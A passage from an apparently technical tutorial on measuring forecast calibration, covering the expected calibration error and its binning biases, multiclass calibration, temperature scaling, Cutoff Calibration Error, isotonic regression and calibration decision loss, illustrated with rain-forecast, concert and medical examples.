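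The ECE can be interpreted as a betting profit. Suppose someone who knows the record trades rain tickets with the forecaster. Each ticket pays 1 if it rains, and its price equals the forecast. This person buys a ticket after forecasts of 0.2 and 0.6, which are too low, and sells one after forecasts of 0.4 and 0.8, which are too high. The profit averages 0.10 a day, the same as the ECE. Gopalan and Hu prove an equivalent result for all forecasters. If a trading rule depends only on the forecast and trades at most one ticket per case, its average profit can't exceed the ECE, and the best such rule achieves it.

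### The procedure for neural networks

A neural network that classifies images gives a probability to every class it knows, such as "cat" or "truck". The ECE that researchers report for it normally uses only the highest of these probabilities, the network's *confidence* in its top answer. Confidences rarely repeat exactly, so the frequencies have to come from groups of similar ones. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, set out the usual procedure:

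1. For each case in a test set, record the confidence and whether the top answer was right.
2. Divide the scale from 0 to 1 into M bins of equal width, and put each case in the bin that contains its confidence.
3. In each bin, calculate the accuracy (the share of right answers) and the mean confidence.
4. Average the absolute differences between the two, weighting each bin by its number of cases.

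If bin m contains nₘ of the n cases, the result is

ECE = (n₁/n) × |accuracy₁ − confidence₁| + … + (n_M/n) × |accuracy_M − confidence_M|.

The same steps give the expected calibration error for probabilities of rain, with the observed frequency of rain in place of the accuracy. For the 400 days, the error depends on the number of bins.

| Number of bins | Forecasts that share a bin | ECE |
|---|---|---|
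| 1 | all four | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 and 0.4; 0.6 and 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.05 |
| 4 | none | 0.10 |
| 15 | none | 0.10 |

With two bins, the errors cancel as they did in the wide windows of the first section. Using top answers gives the same ECE here. A 0.2 chance of rain is a confidence of 0.8 in a dry day, so the record contains 200 answers with a confidence of 0.8 and 200 with a confidence of 0.6. Both groups are right 70 percent of the time, so the ECE is 0.10 with 15 bins and 0 with two.

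### Two biases in opposite directions

Cancellation between positive and negative gaps within a bin can only lower the binned ECE, because the absolute value of an average gap is never larger than the average absolute gap. With unlimited data, the binned ECE is therefore at most the true ECE. Random variation in a limited sample pushes the binned ECE upward.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated network gives 20 answers with a confidence of 0.7. We expect 14 of them to be right, but the share of right answers has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/20), or about 0.10. The absolute gap in this bin averages 0.08, although the true gap is zero. With 2,000 answers in the bin, the average falls to 0.008. Averaging over many bins doesn't remove the error, because ECE takes the absolute value of each gap first. *V-ECE* (2026) points out that binned ECE is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model for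 this reason, and instead evaluates the estimated correction on data not used to fit it.

The size of this error also depends on the network's accuracy. For 20 answers with a confidence of 0.95, the average gap is 0.036, less than half as large as at 0.7. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) shows that the squared gap in a bin is biased upward by exactly the variance of the difference between correctness (1 or 0) and confidence, divided by the number of answers. For the 20 answers at 0.7, this bias is 0.21/20, or 0.0105, the square of the standard error above. The bias is smaller for a more accurate network, so its ECE can be lower than that of a less accurate network that is equally well calibrated.

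Using more bins reduces the cancellation but leaves fewer cases in each bin, which increases the noise. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that binned ECE can be too high or too low on finite samples, and that adding bins does not always improve it. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, prove upper limits on the total bias and use them to derive the best number of bins. By a rough calculation, if the calibration curve is smooth, the cancellation error is at most proportional to 1/M and the noise is proportional to √(M/n), where M is the number of bins and n is the number of test cases. The sum of these shrinks fastest when M grows in proportion to the cube root of n, so if the test set becomes eight times as large, the number of bins should only double.

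### A jump in the exact ECE

Even the exact ECE, without bins or noise, can jump when the forecasts barely change. Gopalan and Hu consider two equally common cases, one where the event never happens and one where it always does. A forecaster who says 1/2 for both has an ECE of 0, because the event happens half the time overall. If the forecaster lowers the first forecast to 1/2 − ε and raises the second to 1/2 + ε, where ε is tiny, the event's frequency is 0 for the first forecast and 1 for the second. Each forecast is then off by 1/2 − ε, so the ECE jumps from 0 to 1/2 − ε.

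With ε = 0.001, the ECE is 0.499, and rounding the forecasts to two decimals brings it back to 0. Binning doesn't remove this sensitivity. An even number of bins, such as 14, has a boundary at 0.5 that separates the two forecasts, so the binned ECE is 0.499. With 15 bins, both forecasts fall in the middle bin and the binned ECE is 0.

The high ECE is partly justified, because the new forecasts sort the two cases perfectly and only their labels are wrong. But the ECE is a poor guide to the calibration distance, which is only 0.001 per forecast here. Other error measures avoid the jump but are somewhat less useful to people who act on the forecasts.

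### Why no fixed sample size is enough

The same sensitivity makes the exact ECE hard to estimate. A forecaster might face a million equally common kinds of case and give each kind a different forecast within 0.001 of 1/2. If every case is a fair coin toss, the ECE is at most 0.001. If instead a single coin toss fixed the outcome of each kind for good, the ECE is about 0.5.

A tester who draws cases at random sees fair coin tosses in both worlds until the same kind of case comes up twice and the tester can check whether the outcome repeats. Among n draws there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability one in a million. A hundred draws give about a 0.5 percent chance of any match, and an even chance takes about 1,200 draws. Gopalan and Hu report that, in general, the number of draws must grow with the square root of the number of kinds. If the forecasts can take any value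 in a range, no kind ever repeats, so no sample size is enough.

Rossellini and colleagues prove a related limit for methods that produce forecasts. If a method learns from n cases and guarantees a small ECE whatever process generates the data, its forecasts for most cases must usually come from a set of at most about n² values, unless the outcomes are almost perfectly predictable. Methods whose output varies continuously therefore cannot give this guarantee, including logistic regression and several popular ways of correcting a network's confidences.

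In practice, researchers estimate ECE by assuming that similar forecasts have similar frequencies, an assumption built into binning. This assumption about the calibration curve is often reasonable, but the test data cannot confirm it. Researchers can't avoid it by dropping the bins, either. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) considers a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, with all the probabilities different and between 1/3 and 2/3. If each forecast has its own bin, the frequency in each bin is 0 or 1, so the measured ECE is at least 1/3. Someone who always says 0.5 gets an ECE of nearly 0 on a large sample.

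Always giving the same forecast generally lowers the ECE. Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing every forecast with the average forecast never increases the measured ECE, whatever the outcomes. The total error stays the same, but with all the forecasts in one group, positive and negative errors can offset each other before the absolute value is taken. For the 400 days, a constant forecast of 0.5 reduces the ECE from 0.10 to 0. Using a classifier's overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer lowers the ECE in the same way.

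### The differences from Dawid's definition

| | Dawid | ECE for neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | a condition at every level | one average over all levels |
| Grouping | windows that shrink | fixed bins |
| Data | an endless sequence, with feedback | a fixed test set |
| Forecasts | any events | whether the top answer is right |
| Other selections of cases | any admissible selection | none |

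Because the ECE is an average, it can tend to zero even when the forecasts at one level fail Dawid's condition. Suppose a forecaster is right every day with forecasts of 0 and 1, except on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when the forecast is 0.9 and it never rains. There are infinitely many such days, so this forecaster isn't well calibrated. But only 1,000 of the first million days are square numbers, so these errors add 0.0009 to the ECE, and their contribution tends to zero. On a test set, an error of 0.5 in one case in a hundred adds only 0.005. The *maximum calibration error*, which takes the largest gap in any bin instead of the average, is closer to requiring calibration at every level, but a single bin with few cases can determine it.

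For a forecaster who uses finitely many values, Dawid's condition does imply that the ECE of the record tends to zero. (This ECE is the total calibration error of the previous section divided by the number of days.)

More data cannot reveal errors that cancel within a fixed bin. If the 400-day pattern continued for a million days, the ECE with two bins would still be 0. Dawid's windows shrink as the record grows, so they eventually separate forecasts of 0.2 from forecasts of 0.4.

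A trained network normally answers a whole test set without learning any outcomes, like the forecaster who writes down a year's forecasts on 31 December, so Dawid's theorem, which requires feedback, doesn't apply to it. Researchers instead assume that the test cases come from the same source as the data they used to build and adjust the network. If the source changes, the calibration can deteriorate with nothing to correct it. When Minderer and colleagues tested image classifiers on artificially blurred and pixelated photographs, the ECE generally rose as the damage got worse.

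Using only the top answers discards information even for a yes-or-no event. Suppose it rains on 30 percent of days after a forecast of 0.2 and on 90 percent after a forecast of 0.8, and the two forecasts are equally common. Both forecasts are too low by 0.1. But the top answers, "dry" and "rain", each have a confidence of 0.8. "Dry" is right 70 percent of the time and "rain" 90 percent, which averages to 80 percent. The ECE for the top answer is therefore 0, while the ECE for rain is 0.10.

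Finally, ECE groups cases only by forecast, so opposite errors on daytime and night-time photographs can cancel out. A tester allowed to use any admissible selection could check the night-time photographs separately.

For a yes-or-no event, an ECE of 0 implies full calibration if ECE is the exact quantity E|E[Y | p] − p|. An average of absolute gaps is zero only if every gap is zero, except on a set of forecasts with probability zero. A binned ECE of 0 implies only that the average forecast in each bin equals the event's frequency in that bin. This amounts to full calibration if every bin contains a single forecast value, as with 15 bins for the 400 days. The frequencies must also be those of the whole population, because on a finite test set the measured gap can be 0 by chance when the true gap is not, or positive when the true gap is 0.

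### Calibration with several classes

When there are more than two classes, ECE tests a much weaker property than full calibration. Three properties are in common use:

- *Confidence calibration*: among the cases where the top answer has probability c, it is right with frequency c.
- *Class-wise calibration*: for each class, among the cases where that class has probability c, it occurs with frequency c.
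- *Full calibration*, as before: given the whole forecast, each class occurs with its forecast probability.

Confidence calibration can require very little, as an example from Resin and colleagues shows, here with weather added. Every day, a forecaster gives dry weather a probability of 0.4, rain 0.3 and snow 0.3. The actual frequencies are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The top answer is always "dry" with a confidence of 0.4, and it is right on 40 percent of days, so the forecaster is confidence calibrated and has an ECE of 0. Class-wise calibration fails because the probabilities for rain and snow are each off by 0.2. Rain would also be a better guess than "dry", since it is more common.

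Resin and colleagues propose checking this last point separately. Their *modal calibration* requires that dry weather be the most frequent outcome among forecasts whose top answer is "dry". This can be checked with only a table of top answers against outcomes.

Class-wise calibration is still weaker than full calibration. Suppose a forecaster uses the following three forecasts equally often.

| Forecast probabilities (dry, rain, snow) | Observed frequencies |
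|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 |
| 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 |

When a class is given a probability of 0.5, it occurs half the time. When it is given 0.25, its frequency is 0.1 after one forecast and 0.4 after another, which average 0.25. The forecaster is therefore both class-wise and confidence calibrated. But after the first forecast, rain occurs four times as often as snow, although both were given a probability of 0.25.

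Full calibration implies both class-wise and confidence calibration, but neither of those implies the other. For a yes-or-no event, class-wise calibration is the same as full calibration, but confidence calibration is still weaker, as the forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 showed. Researchers often settle for confidence calibration because they can check it with one reliability diagram, while class-wise calibration needs a diagram for each class. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, and the 25,000 test images that Guo and colleagues used contain only about 25 per class. Checking full calibration would require groups of images that were given the same list of 1,000 probabilities.

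Papers use different names for confidence calibration. Guo and colleagues call it "perfect calibration". According to Resin and colleagues, some authors call it "top-label calibration", while others reserve that name for a stricter version that requires calibration for each top answer separately.

### What researchers found with ECE

Hartline and colleagues trace the ECE to a 1997 paper by Foster and Vohra. The binned version became familiar in machine learning through Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2015), in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*. They grouped forecasts of yes-or-no events into ten bins and measured the error in the probability of the event itself. In one simulation, a classifier was right 99 percent of the time but had an ECE of 0.14, because its probabilities did not reflect how reliable it was. Their correction method, which averages over many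 ways of choosing bins, reduced the ECE to 0.00.

Guo and colleagues adapted the measure to top answers and applied it to networks that classify images and text. They reported that modern networks were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier. On most datasets the ECE was between 4 and 10 percent, and the confidences were typically too high. The next table gives some of their results with 15 bins.

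| Dataset | Network | ECE before correction | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet-5 (an older, small network) | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-161 | 6.28% | 1.99% |

ECE was higher in networks with more layers, more units per layer, or less weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's internal numbers small. Guo and colleagues suggest a cause but do not claim to have proved it. Training minimizes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class. Once the network classifies nearly all the training images correctly, it can reduce this loss further only by becoming more confident. In one experiment on CIFAR-100, the loss on test images got worse late in training while the share of wrong answers fell from 29 to 27 percent, so the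 network's probabilities got worse as its classifications improved.

*Temperature scaling* corrects the overconfidence with a single number T. Before a network gives probabilities, it calculates a score z for each class. The corrected probability of class k is

exp(zₖ/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + …].

With scores of 3, 1 and 0, the top class has a probability of 0.84 at T = 1 and 0.63 at T = 2. Researchers choose the T that maximizes the probability of the right answers on a separate set of images. The order of the classes stays the same, so the accuracy doesn't change. For a yes-or-no event, the method divides the logit of every forecast by T, which is the same kind of correction medical statisticians make when the calibration slope is not 1.

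More flexible corrections did not always work better. One with thousands of parameters overfitted the images used to fit it and raised the ECE of ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 to 25.49 percent. Guo and colleagues concluded that the miscalibration was mostly simple overconfidence.

The drop from 16.53 to 1.26 percent is far too large to be due to chance, but chance probably accounts for part of the remaining 1.26 percent. The test set had 10,000 images. If these were split equally among 15 bins, a perfectly calibrated network would have an ECE of about 1.2 percent from noise alone. The noise is smaller if most of the confidences lie in the top bins.

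Four years later, Minderer and colleagues re-examined whether accurate modern networks tend to be poorly calibrated, using 180 image classifiers from 16 families, and found no general trend. Several of the newest families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks in the 2017 study, even before temperature scaling. Within most families, larger networks still had a slightly higher ECE on ordinary images, but they tended to be better calibrated on badly damaged ones. The researchers suspect that a network's design matters more for calibration than its size.

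Their study also shows that conclusions can depend heavily on the bins. For one family, the ECE after temperature scaling rose or fell almost linearly with the share of wrong answers. The direction depended on the number of bins, because extra bins add more noise to the ECE of less accurate networks. Noise may also affect their finding that the amount of training data hardly mattered. One network had an ECE of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 after initial training on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. They used 100 bins with about 400 test images each, and a perfectly calibrated bin of that size with an accuracy of 0.8 has an average gap of 0.016. Much of the three values could therefore be noise, which would hide differences in the true errors. The comparison between families is more secure, since it largely held up under the Brier score, which needs no bins.

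Researchers now also calculate ECE for language models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, explain that this requires only a confidence for each answer and a judgement of whether the answer is right. The confidence can be the probability that the model gives to the words of its answer or a percentage that it states when asked, and a model may be well calibrated on one but not the other. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins. Researchers have also not agreed on how to define confidence or correctness for open-ended text, where many different answers are acceptable.

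## Which calibration errors protect decisions made at a cutoff

A concert organiser decides every evening whether to move the next day's concert indoors. Moving it costs 400 in hire charges if the day stays dry, and leaving it outdoors costs 600 in refunds if it rains. If the chance of rain is p, moving the concert has an expected loss of 400(1 − p) and leaving it outdoors has an expected loss of 600p. Moving is at least as good when

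400(1 − p) ≤ 600p, which means p ≥ 0.4.

The costs alone determine this cutoff. If acting needlessly costs a and failing to act costs b, the cutoff is a/(a + b).

The organiser doesn't know the chance of rain, only the forecast probability. If the forecasts are fully calibrated, treating them as the chance of rain is the best way to use them. It rains on a share v of the days with a forecast of v, so moving all the concerts on those days loses an average of 400(1 − v) a day, and moving none of them loses 600v. The organiser can't tell these days apart using the forecast, so the best choice is whichever has the lower average loss, which means moving the concerts if v is at least 0.4. This is true at every forecast level, so no other rule based on the forecast has a lower average loss.

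Conversely, if rain follows a forecast of v with a frequency f different from v, anyone whose cutoff lies between v and f makes the wrong choice on those days. Gopalan and Hu prove both directions for decisions with any number of possible actions.

The forecaster of the 400 days is not fully calibrated, which costs this organiser money. The organiser moves the concert on the 100 days with a forecast of 0.4, but it rains on only 30 of them. The needless moves cost 70 × 400 = 28,000, whereas staying outdoors would have cost 30 × 600 = 18,000. The extra 10,000 averages 25 a day over the whole record.

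To compare people whose losses differ, we can divide all losses by a + b. With a cutoff of c, the loss from acting needlessly is then c and the loss from failing to act is 1 − c, so acting instead of not acting changes the loss by c − Y. In these units, the organiser loses 0.025 a day. Rossellini and colleagues call this the *risk gap*, which is the average loss from acting on the forecasts at face value minus the lowest average loss that any other rule based on the forecasts could achieve.

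### Four errors from one formula

No real forecaster is perfectly calibrated, so what matters in practice is whether a small calibration error guarantees a small risk gap. That depends on how we measure the error. Many of the measures in use are instances of *weighted calibration error*, which is the largest value of

|E[w(p)(Y − p)]|

over some family of weights w, where each w assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every forecast probability. A larger family can detect more kinds of error.

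| Weights allowed | Resulting error | Value for the 400 days |
|---|---|---|
| constants | gap in mean calibration | 0 |
| 1 on an interval of forecasts, 0 elsewhere | Cutoff Calibration Error | 0.025 |
| those with a slope of at most 1 | smooth calibration error | 0.01 |
| all | ECE | 0.10 |

In the 400-day record, the observed frequency is alternately 0.1 above and 0.1 below the forecast, and each level accounts for a quarter of the days. The formula is therefore the absolute value of

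0.025 × [w(0.2) − w(0.4) + w(0.6) − w(0.8)].

With a constant weight, the terms cancel. An interval containing a single level gives 0.025, and a longer interval gives no more because the errors it adds cancel. If the weight's slope is at most 1, the weights at neighbouring levels differ by at most 0.2, so the bracket is at most 0.4 and the error is 0.01. If any weights are allowed, choosing 1, −1, 1 and −1 makes the bracket 4 and gives the ECE.

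Gopalan and Hu interpret the weights as ways to distinguish the real record from a simulated one. The simulation keeps the forecasts but replaces each outcome with the toss of a coin that lands on "rain" with the forecast probability. If the forecasts are fully calibrated, the two records have the same long-run frequencies, so forecasts and outcomes alone can't distinguish them. The ECE is the largest difference between the two records in the frequency of any set of forecast–outcome pairs. For the 400 days, one set with the largest difference consists of rain after forecasts of 0.2 and 0.6 and dry weather after 0.4 and 0.8. These pairs make up 50 percent of the real record but only 40 percent of a typical simulated one.

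Rossellini and colleagues introduced Cutoff Calibration Error in 2025. It is named for decisions to act when a forecast is at or above a cutoff c, which select the forecasts in the interval from c to 1. The definition allows every interval, so it covers every cutoff and also the forecasts between any two cutoffs.

### What a small error guarantees

Rossellini and colleagues prove that the risk gap is at most the ECE at any cutoff. Suppose a forecast p is below the cutoff c, but the event occurs with frequency f above c when p is forecast. Failing to act then loses f − c on average, which is less than f − p. If p is at least c and f is below c, acting loses c − f on average, which is at most p − f. For each forecast value, the loss is therefore at most the gap between forecast and frequency, and the ECE is the average of those gaps.

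Cutoff Calibration Error gives a weaker guarantee, which limits how much the organiser could save by changing the cutoff. Suppose the organiser replaces the cutoff c with a lower one, d. The two rules disagree only about forecasts from d up to c. On those days, switching saves Y − c on average, which is less than the average of Y − p because every p there is below c. Averaged over all days, the saving is therefore at most the Cutoff Calibration Error. The same argument works for a higher cutoff.

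Rossellini and colleagues state this result for all monotone rules, with a limit of twice the Cutoff Calibration Error. The factor of 2 is needed because monotone rules include those that act on low forecasts, and such a rule can disagree with the organiser on two intervals, one on each side of the cutoff. For the 400 days, changing the cutoff can save at most 0.025 a day, which is exactly what the organiser with a cutoff of 0.4 could save.

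The earlier imaginary record with 40 forecast levels, whose frequencies are alternately 0.1 above and 0.1 below the forecasts, shows what the weaker guarantee leaves out. Its Cutoff Calibration Error is only 0.0025, but its ECE is 0.10. Someone with a cutoff of 0.5 can't gain anything by moving it, but could save about 0.005 a day by acting after forecasts of 0.43 and 0.47 (though not 0.45 or 0.49) and not acting after 0.53 and 0.57. Rossellini and colleagues consider comparison with such a selective rule an unrealistic standard, because nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain was between 20 and 50 percent.

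Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, object that restricting the alternatives to monotone rules is somewhat arbitrary and weakens what calibration means for decisions. They add that the restriction may overlook systematic over- or underconfidence. This last point seems mistaken, because an overconfident forecaster's calibration curve usually still rises from left to right, so the best rule just moves the cutoff, and Cutoff Calibration Error limits the loss. The errors it can miss are those that change sign repeatedly along the scale, as in the record with 40 levels.

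Both guarantees extend from two-action decisions to proper scoring rules, after rescaling, because under mild conditions a proper scoring rule is a weighted average of the losses at different cutoffs. *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions* (2026) proves a similar guarantee, again with a factor of 2, for decisions about many classes arranged in a tree.

### A tiny distance from calibration, and a large loss

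The *distance from calibration* is the smallest average change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. It is the earlier calibration distance expressed per case. It is never larger than the ECE, because replacing each forecast with its observed frequency is one way to achieve calibration. But a small distance from calibration doesn't protect decisions made at a cutoff.

Rossellini and colleagues show this with an example that we can put in medical terms. Three patients in four develop a disease. A model gives a probability of 0.749 to everyone who will develop it and 0.751 to everyone who won't. Changing all the forecasts to 0.75 would make them perfectly calibrated, so the distance from calibration is at most 0.001. But a doctor who treats patients with a forecast of at least 0.75 treats exactly the wrong people. With losses of 0.75 for a needless treatment and 0.25 for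 a missed one, the average loss is

0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 3/8.

Treating only the patients with the lower forecast would eliminate the loss, and even treating everyone would halve it. The ECE is 0.376 and the Cutoff Calibration Error is 0.188. The ECE and twice the Cutoff Calibration Error are both just above the loss, so neither guarantee could be much tighter in this case.

The three measures satisfy

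(distance from calibration)²/9 ≤ Cutoff Calibration Error ≤ ECE.

The right-hand inequality holds because the weights for intervals are among those that the ECE allows. The left-hand one follows from dividing the scale into N equal bins and replacing every forecast with the observed frequency in its bin, which gives calibrated forecasts. The spread of forecasts within a bin adds at most 1/N to the average change, and the errors of the N bins add at most the Cutoff Calibration Error each. Choosing N close to one over the square root of the Cutoff Calibration Error balances these two parts and makes the distance at most three times that square root. A small Cutoff Calibration Error therefore guarantees a small distance, but the medical example shows that the reverse is false.

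Rossellini and colleagues also compared the measures in a simulation. In each of 100 runs, they drew a number α between 0 and 1 and set the true probability of the event for a case with characteristic x to

α(1 − 2x)² + (1 − α)x.

When α is near 0, the probability rises steadily with x. When α is near 1, it is high at both ends and low in the middle, which a logistic regression on x can't reproduce. Rossellini and colleagues fitted such a regression to 500 cases and calculated the risk gap at a cutoff of 0.35, using 1,000 new cases with known true probabilities. Runs with a small ECE had small risk gaps, and those with a small Cutoff Calibration Error had small gaps relative to monotone rules. Distance from calibration, which they approximated with the smooth calibration error, was only loosely related to either gap, and sometimes hardly at all. The proofs already guaranteed the first two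 results, so the simulation mainly shows that distance can mislead even with an ordinary model, not just in a contrived example.

### Which errors a sample can reveal

We can estimate a weighted calibration error from a sample only if the sample average of w(p)(Y − p) is close to its true value for all the allowed weights at once. If each weight picks out the forecasts in an interval, n cases with different forecasts can form only about n²/2 groups, too few to match the random pattern of outcomes closely. Weights with a limited slope can't follow that pattern either, because neighbouring forecasts must have similar weights. With no restriction, we can give every rainy day a weight of 1 and every dry day a weight of −1, which is why the ECE can't be estimated when forecasts never repeat.

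Cutoff Calibration Error can be estimated from a sample without bins. Like Sadatsafavi and Petkau's test of full calibration, the calculation keeps a running total of outcome minus forecast, going from the lowest forecast to the highest. It then divides each running total by the number of cases in the sample. The estimate is the highest of these values minus the lowest, counting the starting value of 0. *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed this procedure under another name.

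The result is the largest error over any interval, because the error on an interval is the difference between two values of the running total. For the 400 days, the total twice rises from 0 to 0.025 and falls back to 0, so the result is 0.025.

Rossellini and colleagues prove that, with 95 percent probability, this estimate is within about 22.4/√n of the true value, whatever the forecasts and however the outcomes are generated. For 10,000 cases that bound is 0.22, and guaranteeing an accuracy of 0.01 would take about five million cases. In practice, the estimate is much more accurate than the bound guarantees. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues show that for a perfectly calibrated forecaster with many different forecasts, the estimate averages at most about 0.8/√n by chance alone, or 0.008 for 10,000 cases.

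The 400-day record is too short for Cutoff Calibration Error to distinguish the forecaster from a perfectly calibrated one. Such a forecaster, using the same four numbers equally often, would also have an error of about 0.025 by chance. The chi-squared test in the first section, which treats each level separately, showed that a calibrated forecaster would be very unlikely to produce this record. Cutoff Calibration Error lets neighbouring errors cancel, which makes it easier to estimate but less sensitive to errors that alternate in sign.

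Researchers can also estimate the smooth calibration error. The distance from calibration, as Rossellini and colleagues define it, depends on more than the forecasts and outcomes, so it strictly can't be estimated from those data alone, although they describe it as if it can. If nothing is known about the 400 days except their forecasts, making the forecasts calibrated takes an average change of 0.1. But suppose further information picks out 10 rainy days with a forecast of 0.2 and 10 dry days with a forecast of 0.4. Exchanging their forecasts corrects both levels, and a similar exchange corrects 0.6 and 0.8. Only 40 forecasts change, by 0.2 each, so the average change is 0.02.

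Gopalan and Hu report that the smallest distance consistent with the forecasts and outcomes is between half and twice the smooth calibration error, and the largest is at most four times the square root of the smallest. The forecasts and outcomes therefore give only a range for the distance.

### Correcting forecasts with isotonic regression and Platt scaling

Someone who finds a large error can use past cases to correct future forecasts. One method is *isotonic regression*, which averages neighbouring values that are in the wrong order, as in the section on threshold calibration. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm applies it to the individual outcomes, sorted by forecast, with tied forecasts starting at their average outcome. The resulting values are the corrected forecasts. If the sorted outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1, the second value is higher than the third, so both become 1/2. The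 third value is now higher than the fourth, so the second, third and fourth all become 1/3. The final values are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1.

*Platt scaling* fits a logistic regression of the outcomes on the original forecasts, and uses

1/(1 + exp(−a − bp))

as the corrected forecast, where a and b are the fitted numbers. It needs less data because it estimates only two numbers, but it can produce only S-shaped corrections.

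In the 400-day record, the observed frequencies are already in increasing order, so isotonic regression changes the forecasts to 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7 and removes all the error. Platt scaling changes them to about 0.26, 0.41, 0.59 and 0.74. This reduces the ECE from 0.10 to 0.08 but increases the Cutoff Calibration Error from 0.025 to 0.029, because the errors at the two middle levels grow. More days with the same frequencies wouldn't help Platt scaling, because the record's calibration curve is flat at 0.3 and again at 0.7, and the curve that Platt scaling fits can level off only towards 0 and 1.

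Rossellini and colleagues prove that this difference is general. With isotonic regression, the Cutoff Calibration Error on new cases shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by √n, whatever the original forecasts. Platt scaling has no such guarantee, and they give an example with four equally common forecasts (0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1) in which the corrected forecasts remain miscalibrated even with unlimited data. They propose using the Platt-scaled forecasts only if their measured Cutoff Calibration Error is below a chosen tolerance, and otherwise giving every case the overall frequency. This repair is safe, but when the check fails it discards all the forecasts' information about individual cases. With enough data, isotonic regression would be the better fallback.

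### Calibration decision loss

In 2024, Hu and Wu proposed measuring the harm to decisions directly instead of inferring it from the error in the forecasts. Their *calibration decision loss* is the largest average payoff that anyone could lose by taking the forecasts at face value instead of using the best rule based on them. It covers all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1 and any number of actions.

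For the 400 days it is 0.05. Suppose the organiser can also put up a large tent. An outdoor concert pays 1 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, an indoor one pays the reverse, and the tent pays slightly more than 0.6 in any weather. An organiser who trusts the forecasts uses the tent when the forecast is 0.4 or 0.6. But an outdoor concert would pay 0.7 on average after a forecast of 0.4, and so would an indoor one after a forecast of 0.6. The organiser therefore loses almost 0.1 on half of the days, or almost 0.05 a day overall, and no other decision problem gives a larger loss.

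Gopalan and Hu give the relationship with the ECE:

ECE² ≤ calibration decision loss ≤ 2 × ECE.

Both limits are nearly attainable. Suppose a forecaster always gives 0.5 for an event that happens 55 percent of the time, so the ECE is 0.05. Someone who relies on this forecast and wins 1 for guessing the outcome correctly might bet against the event and win 45 percent of the time instead of 55 percent, an average loss of 0.10. Now suppose the forecasts are spread evenly from 0.05 to 1, and each is 0.05 too high. The ECE is still 0.05, but the calibration decision loss is less than 0.003. At any single cutoff, only forecasts up to 0.05 above it lead to a wrong decision. These are about a twentieth of all cases, and each wrong decision does little harm because the true frequency is close to the cutoff.

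The ECE can thus greatly exaggerate the harm to any one person. This also makes calibration decision loss easier to control when forecasts are made day by day. Hu and Wu found a randomised method that keeps the total loss over T days to the order of √T × log T on every sequence, which no method can do for the total ECE.

Because the calibration decision loss is at least ECE², it is as hard to estimate from a sample as the ECE. In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) investigated which restrictions make estimation possible. They still consider every bounded proper loss, but compare the forecasts only with versions produced by a chosen family of corrections. The number of cases needed depends on the family's VC dimension, which is the largest number of forecasts it can divide into "act" and "don't act" in every possible way. The VC dimension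 is 1 for increasing corrections, which can only move the cutoff, so a moderate sample is enough.

No sample is large enough for corrections that change slowly with the forecast, even though the same restriction on weights makes the smooth calibration error easy to estimate. A slowly changing correction can stay very close to the cutoff and still cross it any number of times. Each crossing reverses the decision, so these corrections can divide any set of forecasts in every possible way.

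Gopalan and colleagues also prove that, apart from constant factors, the loss relative to increasing corrections lies between the square of the Cutoff Calibration Error and the Cutoff Calibration Error itself, so if either measure is close to zero, the other is too. They show that isotonic regression, given enough data, does almost as well as the best increasing correction for every bounded proper loss at once. People who weigh errors differently can therefore use the same corrected forecasts.

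### Robustness or protection

No error measure can both limit the loss at every cutoff and change only slightly when the forecasts do, though people might reasonably want both. In the alternating example from the section on Oakes's adversary, it rains after every forecast of 0.499 and stays dry after every forecast of 0.501. Someone with a cutoff of 0.5 is wrong every day, so a measure that limits this person's loss must be large. Moving every forecast by 0.001, to 0.5, makes the forecasts perfectly calibrated, so the measure must then be zero.

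| Error | Forecasts of 0.499 and 0.501 | All forecasts 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.501 | 0 |
| Cutoff Calibration Error | 0.25 | 0 |
| Smooth calibration error | 0.0005 | 0 |

Whether the large or the small number is more appropriate depends on where people's cutoffs are. Hartline and colleagues propose a measure, the *averaged two-bin calibration error*, that chooses a cutoff at random between 0 and 1, squares the total error on each side of it, and averages over all possible cutoffs. Its expected value is lowest for a forecaster who announces the true probabilities, so unlike the ECE, it doesn't reward giving everyone the same forecast. It also changes smoothly with the forecasts, because a random cutoff falls between 0.499 and 0.501 only one time in 500. Averaging over cutoffs is reasonable if people's cutoffs are spread widely between 0 and 1, but the average can be small even when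 the error is large at the single cutoff set by a hospital's guidelines.

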